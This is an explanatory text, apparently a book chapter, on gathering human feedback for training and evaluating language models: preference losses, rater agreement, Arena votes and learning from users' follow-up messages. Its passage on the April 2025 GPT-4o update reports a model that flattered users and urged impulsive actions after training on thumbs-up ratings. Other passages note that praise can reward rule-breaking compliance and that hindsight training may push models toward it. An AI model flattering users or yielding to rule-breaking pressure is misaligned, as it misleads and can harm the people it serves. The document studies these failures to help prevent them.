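A ranking of K responses contains K(K-1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The team dropped tied pairs. Ranking nine responses therefore yields up to 36 comparisons from little reading, but they contain less information than 36 separate choices because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C.

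The team first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass could include eight separate updates on the same text. The reward model could then memorise which responses had won instead of learning what made them better. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses:

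loss for one prompt = -(1/(K(K-1)/2)) × the sum of log σ(r_w - r_l) over its pairs

The symbols are the same as in Meta's loss. Averaging over pairs means that a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. The method also saves computation, because the reward model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses those scores in all 36 differences. Scoring each pair separately would take 72 scores.

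The team tested whether the reward model had learned only preferences specific to its own raters by dividing the raters into five groups and training on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the model learned also applied to other raters, at least those hired in the same way.

The criteria for a "better" response changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but the instructions for the final evaluation reversed that order for most tasks. Pooling the two sets would mix judgments based on different criteria, so each judgment needs a record of which instructions applied.

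### Choices, rankings and scores

Unlike choices and rankings, scores make it possible to compare responses to different prompts, but only if raters keep the same standard throughout.

HelpSteer2 allows an unusually direct comparison of ratings and rankings because raters both scored and compared the same responses. They scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better response in each pair. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the strength of preference (0.90), but raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

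Wang and colleagues also tried converting the HelpSteer2 scores into preference pairs, but in early experiments this produced comparatively weak reward models. Training directly on the scores and training directly on raters' preferences worked about equally well. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the best model trained only on scores reached 93.0%, and the best trained only on preferences reached 92.7%. Training on the helpfulness scores first and then on preferences reached 93.7%. However, the raters had scored the responses just before comparing them, which might have affected their preferences.

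The best preference result used the strength labels in a different way from Meta's margin. It multiplied the loss by the strength:

loss = -m log σ(r_w - r_l)

The value of m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" rating has three times the influence of a "slightly better" one. This weighting raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%, while subtracting a margin gave no improvement.

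These differences are small, and when Nvidia published HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues argued that the test, RewardBench, was no longer useful for the best reward models, partly because many already scored above 95% and partly because formatting sometimes revealed the right answer. For HelpSteer3 they collected preferences and reasons but no scores. Reward models trained on it scored about ten points above earlier ones on two harder tests. But the new data also had more raters, harder prompts and more languages, so this result doesn't show that preferences are better than scores.

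### Comparing whole conversations

These judgments all concern single responses, so they miss faults such as repetition. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) therefore has observers compare complete conversations.

An observer sees two conversations side by side, one with each of the two models being compared. The models' messages are in colour and the human messages are in grey, because the observer should judge only the models. The observer must choose one of the two in answer to a single question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Researchers count the wins over many pairs of conversations and use a binomial test to check whether one model's lead could be due to chance.

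Each person judges only a few pairs, and no pair appears twice. Everyone starts with a control question that compares a weak chatbot's conversation with one between two people. The team discards all judgments from anyone who prefers the chatbot, and from anyone who never gives a reason.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of wording the question. Observers agreed 86.7% of the time on which speaker was interesting when the question contrasted "interesting" with "boring", but only 69.6% when it asked who was more boring. About 20 people answered each version, all about the same hand-picked pair, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. The procedure is still worth copying with more pairs, since it can reveal a confusing question before a large batch starts.

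The conversations can also be self-chats, in which the model writes both sides. Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots this way, and six of them ranked in the same order as in conversations with people. The exception was a Hugging Face chatbot, which narrowly beat three of the others in conversations with people, winning 51% to 55% of comparisons. In self-chats, it quickly fell into unnatural exchanges and lost to all six, winning 16% to 42% of comparisons. Observers had good reason to dislike these exchanges, but no user would ever have had them.

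*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes the sensible compromise of using self-chats for some early design decisions and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

In a self-chat, no one says that the advice didn't work, changes their mind or returns to something they mentioned ten messages ago. Both sides also share misunderstandings, so neither is likely to correct the other. These limitations matter more for an assistant than for the small-talk chatbots of 2019, because an assistant needs someone with a problem to solve. A model can play that person, but it may describe its problem more clearly than a real user would and accept a mediocre solution too readily.

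### Measuring agreement

Suppose two observers read 100 responses and mark each one as relevant or not.

| | Second observer: relevant | Second observer: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| First observer: relevant | 40 | 20 |
| First observer: not relevant | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 responses. But the first calls 60% of responses relevant and the second 50%, so even if they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

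κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement) = (0.7 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4

If two raters each call 92 of 100 responses relevant and they agree on 86, their raw agreement is 86%. Chance alone would give about 85%, so kappa is only 0.05. High raw agreement can therefore just mean that almost all responses received the same mark.

Ordinary kappa weights all disagreements equally. With quadratic weights, a four-point disagreement on a five-point scale counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Like kappa, it equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

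Filtering can make agreement look much better than it was. For HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa of the annotators' original preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the team removed outlying judgments and disputed comparisons, and to 0.878 after they also excluded ties. Together, these steps removed about 30% of the comparisons. The two higher figures therefore describe the cleaned labels, as does HelpSteer3's 0.890.

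*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) reports rater agreement on each of seven qualities. Its dataset, CRSArena-Eval, contains 20,962 judgments of 467 conversations between people and nine chatbots that make recommendations. The 109 raters were observers, and at least three judged each item.

| Quality | What observers judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether one response makes sense and meets the user's interests | 0.612 |
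| Overall impression | How well the chatbot performed in the whole conversation | 0.572 |
| Understanding | Whether it understood the request and tried to fulfil it | 0.496 |
| Task completion | Whether the user finally accepted a suggestion | 0.482 |
| Interestingness | Whether one response makes the user want to continue | 0.375 |
| Efficiency | Whether a suggestion matched the user's interests within three interactions | 0.289 |
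| Interest arousal | Whether it tried to spark interest in something new | 0.226 |

Agreement on efficiency was among the lowest, even though it was a yes-or-no question that sounds almost factual, probably in part because observers had to guess what the user liked. Agreement on relevance and overall impression was much higher. However, raters can agree on a quality without judging it separately if their overall impression influences every rating (the halo effect).

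Joko compares his average alpha of 0.436 with 0.327 for the same qualities in an older dataset, and attributes the difference to the higher quality of his judgments. His raters had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and he excluded those who did badly on hidden test questions. But the older dataset contains conversations between two people, which may have been harder to tell apart because they differed less in quality. Several of his chatbots also date from 2019 to 2022, and agreement might be lower for current models whose faults are less obvious.

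People can't be expected to agree with each other much more often than they agree with their own earlier choices. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again only 68% of the time. They could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may have been ties instead of reversals. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%.

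The 68% would result if each person had a stable preference but clicked on the other response one time in five, because two clicks would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under that assumption, even a perfect reward model could predict only 80% of single clicks. Because of this inconsistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where people had called one response much better.

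The people in the retest judged answers to their own questions. Observers might be more consistent because they follow written criteria, or less consistent because they have to guess the user's intentions each time. A team can measure this by mixing a small share of comparisons that each rater has already judged into their work a few days later.

### Signs of trouble in a batch

Raters may skim long transcripts. An average HelpSteer3 comparison has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, so a rater who finishes in thirty seconds hasn't read it all. Other signs of skimming are rating times that don't grow with length and written reasons that mention only the last message. Joko's interface made observers rate every response before they could rate the whole conversation. A hidden test question also works well if the answer depends on something the user wrote near the beginning.

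Scores can drift between days as raters become stricter or more lenient. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources, a fixed model and human writers, in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred the model would have suggested that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. The same check can reveal differences between vendors. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's raters mostly gave clear preferences and another's mostly gave slight ones, but the second vendor had the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier. Having both vendors rate the same set of comparisons would have shown whether the raters or the prompts were responsible.

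When raters lack context, they skip many items or give reasons that begin "assuming the user wants". Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They also stopped asking whether a response was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. More specific questions, such as whether the response contained violent content, required less guesswork. If the team has the user's earlier messages, showing them to raters may solve the problem. Otherwise, it may be better to leave such prompts to live chat participants.

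With too few raters, a team can't distinguish a real difference of opinion from a mistake. If people are evenly divided over a pair, three raters will split two to one 75% of the time. If 90% of people prefer the same response, three raters will still split 27% of the time, so a single split is weak evidence of real disagreement. With ten raters, at least eight will choose the same response about 93% of the time when 90% of people prefer it, but only 11% of the time when people are evenly divided. Collecting ten judgments for every pair would be wasteful, but a team can start with three and send a sample of the split pairs to seven more people.

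## Collecting feedback from people who use a deployed model

Once a model is in public use, its developer can collect live chat feedback from users without paying them. Users can click a thumb up or down, choose between two responses when the product offers them, or vote on a comparison website. Many also give implicit feedback when their next message reveals what they think of a response. Like paid participants, these users are talking with the model when they judge it, but they have had no training in judging responses and mostly decide when to do it.

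| Signal | What the developer records | Who gives it | How sparse it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | One mark on one response, sometimes with a comment | Users who feel like clicking | Most responses get no click |
| Choice between two responses | Both responses and the user's pick | Users to whom the product shows two responses | As often as the developer dares to interrupt |
| Arena vote | The conversation, the two models, and a win, a tie or "both are bad" | Visitors who came to compare models | Common, since voting is the purpose of the site |
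| Implicit feedback | The user's next message | Users who continue the conversation | Missing when the user leaves |

### Thumbs and choices inside the product

Thumbs are among the most common ways to collect feedback on deployed models, according to Lambert. They cost the user one click, but the people who click aren't a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people get a response, 900 like it, and 100 don't. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click, the developer receives nine thumbs up and five thumbs down. About 36% of the clicks are negative, although only 10% of the users were unhappy. (These rates are made up.)

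When a product asks users to choose between two responses, the developer decides when to ask, so it can pick conversations at random. But users are trying to finish a task and may click either response just to continue. Lambert gives an example from his own use of ChatGPT in which the two responses had very similar content, so his choice could provide little evidence about which model was better. Depending on the product, the developer may train on these choices or only use them to compare models.

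### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

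OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. According to this second post, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data.

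Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response one point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the flattering response ends up 0.64 points behind. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, it ends up 0.08 points ahead, and training starts to reward flattery. The primary signal hasn't changed its verdict but now counts for less. (OpenAI gives no weights, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

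OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes training the same model without the thumbs signal. The signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the accounts don't show how much.

Results from tests before release were mostly good. The model did well on stored test prompts. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks didn't test for. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It released the model and later said this was the wrong call.

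The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices among the measures it uses in such tests, so it partly judged the update by the kind of feedback it had used to train it. If users give more thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. A developer that trains on user approval therefore needs a final check that doesn't depend on it, such as observers who look specifically for undue agreement.

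After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a user may rate advice about a job or a relationship within seconds and discover months later that it was bad.

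### Votes on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids some of these problems because its visitors come to compare models and don't know which two they are talking to. But their conversations differ from ordinary ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared Arena conversations with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat was closer to everyday use.

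The best-known criticism of Arena, made in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), is that a few companies could test several private versions of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the others, even though *Chatbot Arena* had presented the site as an open comparison. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

The highest of many scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of five points, the highest of 27 scores will be about ten points too high on average. The versions presumably differed, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. Testing versions privately is a reasonable way to find out which one people prefer. The distortion comes from publishing the winning score without collecting new votes on that version or disclosing the other attempts.

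The second complaint is that the site gave developers of proprietary models more data, because it showed their models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Even limited extra Arena data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test with prompts from the same source, by up to 112% relative to its original score.

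The 112% is the largest gain, and comes from a test that resembles the training data. The gain shows that a model can learn what Arena's visitors ask and like. Whether that makes the model better for other people depends on how closely they resemble those visitors. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive responses are to typical users rather than how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Unequal access to data doesn't by itself establish this, but the warning about long tasks is sound, because a visitor who votes after one or two turns hasn't seen the model attempt a long task.

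An open website is also easier to manipulate than a paid collection. Hiding the models' names doesn't stop a voter who recognises a model's style from voting for it every time. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally rated opponents. If supporters add 100 wins, its share rises to 51.6%, which is worth about 11 Elo points and could move it past several close rivals. If the site draws two models at random from 100, any one model appears in only one conversation in 50, so supporters would need about 5,000 conversations to cast those 100 votes. A site can make this harder by limiting votes per visitor and looking for people who almost always vote for one developer's models.

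Arena votes are also awkward to train on, because one vote may cover several turns and most of the responses come from other developers' models.

### How users give feedback without being asked

Most users never visit Arena and seldom click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many tell the model when it has misunderstood them. Liu and colleagues sorted the feedback in users' messages with an earlier scheme by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend. It has five categories: praising the response, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information.

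Estimates of how often users give feedback in their messages vary widely, even for the same dataset. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted messages instead of conversations, and classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as another attempt with feedback and 1.25% as praise.

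Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. A user who writes "Now add an example" could be complaining that an example was missing or simply moving on to the next step. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 look for 18 specific signs, such as gratitude or a request for revision, while the other two groups used broader categories that included clarifications.

Automatic detection adds its own errors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every follow-up in their 109 hand-labelled conversations from both datasets. It found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini was a small model and newer ones may do better, but two of the researchers didn't fully agree with each other either (kappa 0.70).

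Users who write follow-ups are also not representative of all users. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback, probably because users who had what they needed had already left. A user whose problem is solved at once may leave without giving any feedback.

### How "no, I meant the 2024 figures" becomes training data

Suppose a user asks, "How many electric cars did Norway buy?" The model gives the figure for 2023, and the user replies, "No, I meant the 2024 figures." A typical pipeline first has a language model classify the reply as a correction. It then saves the original question as the context and the 2023 answer as the worse response. Finally, a language model writes a new answer given the correction, which the pipeline saves as the better response.

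| Context | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| "How many electric cars did Norway buy?" | A new answer with the 2024 figure | The original answer with the 2023 figure |

This looks like a preference pair from a paid live chat, but only the complaint about the first response comes from a person. The user never saw the better response. That response may contain the wrong figure for 2024, and the user might have found it too long.

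The context is also incomplete because the question doesn't mention 2024, so the model learns to give 2024 figures when nobody has specified a year. That is an improvement if most people want the latest figures, but if this user needed 2024 figures for one particular report, the model learns to guess. A developer can include the correction in the context, but then the pair mainly teaches the model to follow explicit corrections, which it can often do already.

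### Liu and colleagues: useful for understanding users, noisy for training

Users in Liu and colleagues' labelled conversations seemed to be complaining about poor answers rather than refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, and they were about as common after praise or in random conversations as before complaints.

Praise was less reliable. In the Arena conversations, requests that led to praise were lower in quality than random requests and slightly more toxic. Many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it for complying to encourage it to continue. If a developer rewarded every response that users praised, it would reward some of the responses it most wants to prevent. WildChat had less of this kind of praise, and its requests that led to praise had the highest average quality.

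The researchers then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on new responses from the stronger GPT-4o-mini. They compared training on responses to random requests, to requests where the user had complained, and to those same requests but written with access to the complaint. Each condition used 20,000 conversations. The table shows the WildChat results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. GPT-4 graded both, and higher scores are better.

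| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | -19.0 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results on the short questions but hurt them on the long ones, where training on random requests worked best. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below its starting point. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model and would have happened without user feedback.

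One explanation from Liu and colleagues fits the question about Norway. WildBench requests are detailed and clear, so a model that has learned to act on wishes people didn't express may follow those requests less closely. Scores from a reward model give this some support. In the Arena data, the reward model scored the response written with access to the complaint higher than one written from scratch 48% of the time when the reward model's input included the complaint, and only 19% of the time when it didn't.

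They also used a method called KTO to train directly on praise as a positive label and complaints as a negative one. The results were mixed, and Vicuna's WildBench score fell with both datasets.

### WildFeedback: turning complaints into pairs

Shi and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion a year earlier. For each conversation with feedback, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as concise and direct answers. A model then wrote the better response, with instructions that included this summary and a request to keep the response safe. In one version of the data, GPT-4 wrote the better response and the original ChatGPT response was the worse one. In the other, the model in training wrote both, so the pairs were on-policy. The whole set has 20,281 pairs.

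When small models wrote responses that were meant to be better, only about half of these matched the user's preferences more closely than the alternative, compared with over 70% for GPT-4. Shi and colleagues therefore discarded the small models' pairs in which the response meant to be better was not the closer match.

Training on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback raised the win rate of the model Phi 3 on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 24.3% to 34.9% after correcting for response length. Training on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose the better response without input from users, raised it to 32.5%. For Qwen 2, UltraFeedback did slightly better, at 40.6% against 39.4%, but WildFeedback led by 42.6% to 38.3% when the model wrote its own responses. These results suggest that users' complaints can help, but much of the gain over the starting models came from preference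 training that didn't need them.

The advantage was clearer on WildFeedback's own test set. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback won 45.5% of comparisons with the version trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the GPT-4 judge had a checklist of what the user wanted. The checklist is a fair way to test whether a model has learned users' wishes, but GPT-4 also wrote the summaries and many of the responses, so any misreading of the users could go unnoticed.

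### RLHI: users' histories and a strict filter

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried two methods that they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The first resembles WildFeedback. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a poor response based on the user's follow-up, and the rewrite and the original formed a preference pair. The training context also included a short description of the user's general preferences, which a language model wrote from the user's earlier conversations. In the second method, Llama generated 64 responses to a request and a reward model used the same description to pick the best and worst, so the user didn't need to follow up on the response.

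The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. As in EngGPT2 and HelpSteer3, the users' follow-up messages no longer matched the responses before them. For example, if ChatGPT had given figures for the wrong year and Llama gave the right ones, the user's reply "No, I meant the 2024 figures" would make Llama's good response look bad.

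The first method raised Llama's AlpacaEval score from 20.9% to 35.2%. But when Jin and colleagues had Llama rewrite its responses without seeing the follow-up, it still scored 34.7%. On Arena-Hard, another general test, the scores were 51.2 with the follow-ups and 50.0 without them. So the follow-ups themselves added very little to general performance.

Training with follow-ups helped more on a test built around individual users. OpenAI's o3 model summarised what each of 100 WildChat users had wanted in the past, then judged responses to those users. Llama won 52.0% of comparisons against the original ChatGPT responses when trained with follow-ups, and 46.3% when trained without them. Ten human observers also preferred the version trained with follow-ups to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the version trained without follow-ups, so the evidence for the 5.7-point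 difference comes only from o3.

Filtering had a much larger effect than the follow-ups. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and applied a further quality filter. With filtering, the first method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the general ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. A developer therefore needs a fairly good reward model before using this data, and some of the improvement may reflect preferences already built into that model instead of the users' preferences.

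Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This variety of users is a clear strength of feedback from deployment, since a small regular group of paid participants can't provide it.

### SDPO: learning from the follow-up word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting the response. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses the model's ability to judge its own words in hindsight. It first calculates how probable the model found each token of a response. Then it puts the user's next message into the prompt, tells the model to use it as guidance, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The signal for each token is

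A = log(probability with the next message/probability without it)

Suppose "2023" had a probability of 0.6 in the answer about Norway and drops to 0.05 once the prompt includes the correction. Then A is about -2.5, and training makes "2023" less probable there. A word such as "cars" has about the same probability with or without the correction, so A is close to zero and training has little effect on it. An unrelated next message, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, also gives values close to zero, so the method needs no separate step to detect feedback.

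The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection, which contained some 50,000 follow-ups. The table shows the results for the two Qwen models.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
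| ArenaHard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most of the gains are small. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, also improved slightly or stayed level on every test. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but fell to 13.4 on the difficult ArenaHard prompts. This result is modest, but better than RLHI's results would suggest for unselected data.

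The responses in these conversations came from older GPT models, so the data was off-policy. SDPO might work better on a deployed model's own conversations, where users are responding to what that model wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this kind of learning only with simulated users. For a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the updated model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and it adapted when the preference reversed. However, a language model both played the user and judged the answers, and real people state their preferences less consistently.

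SDPO also can't distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones. If a user keeps pushing the model to break its rules, the hindsight version may comply more readily, and training will move the model toward that behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt, which might limit this. They also call for transparency and consent when developers use people's conversations this way.

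### Why the results differ

The main reason is probably that the researchers compared their models with different baselines. A fair test of the follow-ups requires repeating the same training without them.

| Work | Who wrote the better response | What follow-ups added to the same training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Higher MT-Bench scores in three of four settings, lower WildBench scores in all four |
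| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 or the model in training | Not tested directly |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 to 1.2 points on general tests, 5.7 on the user-based test |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Nobody | Not tested directly |

The two groups that made this comparison found little or no consistent benefit on general tests. WildFeedback and SDPO reported clearer gains, but mostly relative to the starting model or to different data.

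Other differences between the four works matter too. Liu and colleagues didn't filter their rewrites with a reward model, and they showed their models only the new responses. Jin and colleagues used both responses in each pair and found that this worked better than copying only the good one. SDPO adjusts the model's own words, so it doesn't need to copy another model's style. The tests also measure different skills, and a test that gives the judge the user's wishes will favour models trained on such wishes. Jin and colleagues varied the filter and the training method separately, but only within their own project, so we can't tell how much each difference explains the gap between the four works.

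The experiments support using follow-ups to learn what particular people want, but the evidence that follow-ups make a model better for everyone is weaker. Before building a large pipeline, a developer could regenerate responses to the same requests without the follow-ups to see whether using them improves anything.

### Feedback from support agents during their work

Professionals who use a model at work can give more careful feedback than ordinary users. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 40 customer support agents at Airbnb judge a model's suggestions while they handled more than 5,000 real cases. The agents had time to judge because customers wrote through a messaging channel where a reply within hours was acceptable.

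For each case, the agent saw two suggested replies and chose the better one. They also recorded whether they would use it and why, rated the help articles it was based on, and added any information the model had lacked. The agents handled about 11 such cases a day and stayed about as productive as colleagues who didn't give feedback. They resemble participants because they needed a usable reply at that moment, but they still had to estimate the customer's satisfaction.

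Airbnb had previously used separate annotators, who worked from stored logs. Reviewers checked whether each judgment was consistent with the reply the customer received. For preferences, agreement rose from 0.635 with the annotators to 0.832 with the agents. For the relevance of help articles, it rose from 0.436 to 0.923. But the tools had changed as well as the timing, and the agents had written the replies themselves, which makes it easier for their judgments to match.

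A second experiment with about 2,000 cases kept the tools the same and changed only the timing, with some agents judging during the case and others afterward. The timing made almost no difference to preferences, decisions to use a reply or ratings of articles. Only the reports of missing information improved with immediate judgment, from 63.9% agreement to 76.5%. The agents seem to have remembered which reply was better but forgotten some of what they had looked up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend asking about missing information immediately and leaving the other questions until after the customer has a reply.

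Training on the live data also improved the search component, which then found 70.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 67.0% after training on the stored-log judgments and 63.4% before. However, a language model had filtered out inconsistent examples from the live data. Without that filter the result was again 67.0%, so the filter may have contributed as much to the gain as the live setting. The test cases also came from the live collection, which may have favoured models trained on it.

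Whether the agents adopted a reply added information beyond their stated preferences. Training only on clear preferences raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766, but the model cited the right sources less often, and its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only pairs where the agent had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Other products can record similar evidence, such as whether a programmer keeps suggested code or a writer sends a drafted email, without asking users another question.

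## What each method costs and which differences it detects

A judgment usually costs less in transcript rating than in live chat because reading a conversation takes less time than holding one. But the number of judgments a team needs to tell two models apart depends heavily on the method. If live chat participants prefer the better model 80% of the time and transcript raters prefer it only 60% of the time, the team needs about ten times as many judgments from the raters.

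The main direct comparison, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), dates from just before ChatGPT. It tested five methods on the same three pairs of chatbots. These chatbots made small talk and had at most 2.7 billion parameters, so the exact results are out of date. A team working with current models should run a small pilot before relying on these results.

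### Five methods, three pairs of chatbots

Participants received two sentences describing a person and played that person in a conversation. The first message was always "Hi!", and each side wrote six messages.

| Method | Who judges | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Live choice | Participant | Picks one of two responses at every turn, one from each model |
| Live marks | Participant | Marks each response of one model as good or not |
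| Final score | Participant | Scores one model from 1 to 5 after the conversation |
| Log comparison | Observer | Compares two stored conversations between a person and a model |
| Self-chat comparison | Observer | Compares two stored self-chats |

Log and self-chat comparisons followed the ACUTE-Eval procedure. Raters said which model they would prefer in a long conversation, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting.

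All three pairs compared BlenderBot with another model. In the length pair, the other model was BlenderBot without its minimum of 20 tokens per response. In the size pair, it had the same training data but 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion. In the fine-tuning pair, it was the same size as BlenderBot but was trained only on Reddit posts, with no further training on dialogue.

Smith and colleagues expected the full BlenderBot to be better in every pair, so they treated a higher win rate as the sign of a more sensitive method. This assumption is reasonable for the fine-tuning pair, where the opponent often wrote nonsense. It is more doubtful for the length pair, because a method that biases raters towards long responses would also produce a high win rate.

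The hours of rater time look similar until one checks what they bought.

| Method | Average rater hours | What the hours cover | Average number of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live choice | 5.73 | One pair of models, one question | 231 choices |
| Log or self-chat comparison | 6.03 | One pair of models, one question | 324 comparisons |
| Live marks and final score together | 4.39 | One model, all three questions | 411 marks and 68 scores per question |

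Covering three pairs of models and three questions took more than 50 hours with live choice, but only about 18 hours with live marks and final scores, which needed 4.39 hours for each of four models. Live choice gave fairly similar win rates for all three questions, so asking them in separate conversations tripled the time it took and added little information.

The 231 choices came from about 39 conversations, at an average of 9 minutes each. Participants who talked with a single model took only about 4 minutes per conversation, even though they marked every response for three qualities. People in the live-choice task had to read two responses and write a reason at every turn, which probably explains most of the difference.

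These hours exclude the work of people whose data the researchers threw out, for instance because they wrote fewer than three words per message or kept repeating their first message. A team pays for at least some of that work too.

### No method was best on all three pairs

The table shows how often BlenderBot won, as a range across the three questions. For live marks and final scores, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of the two models at random and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher.

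| Method | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live choice | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Live marks | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
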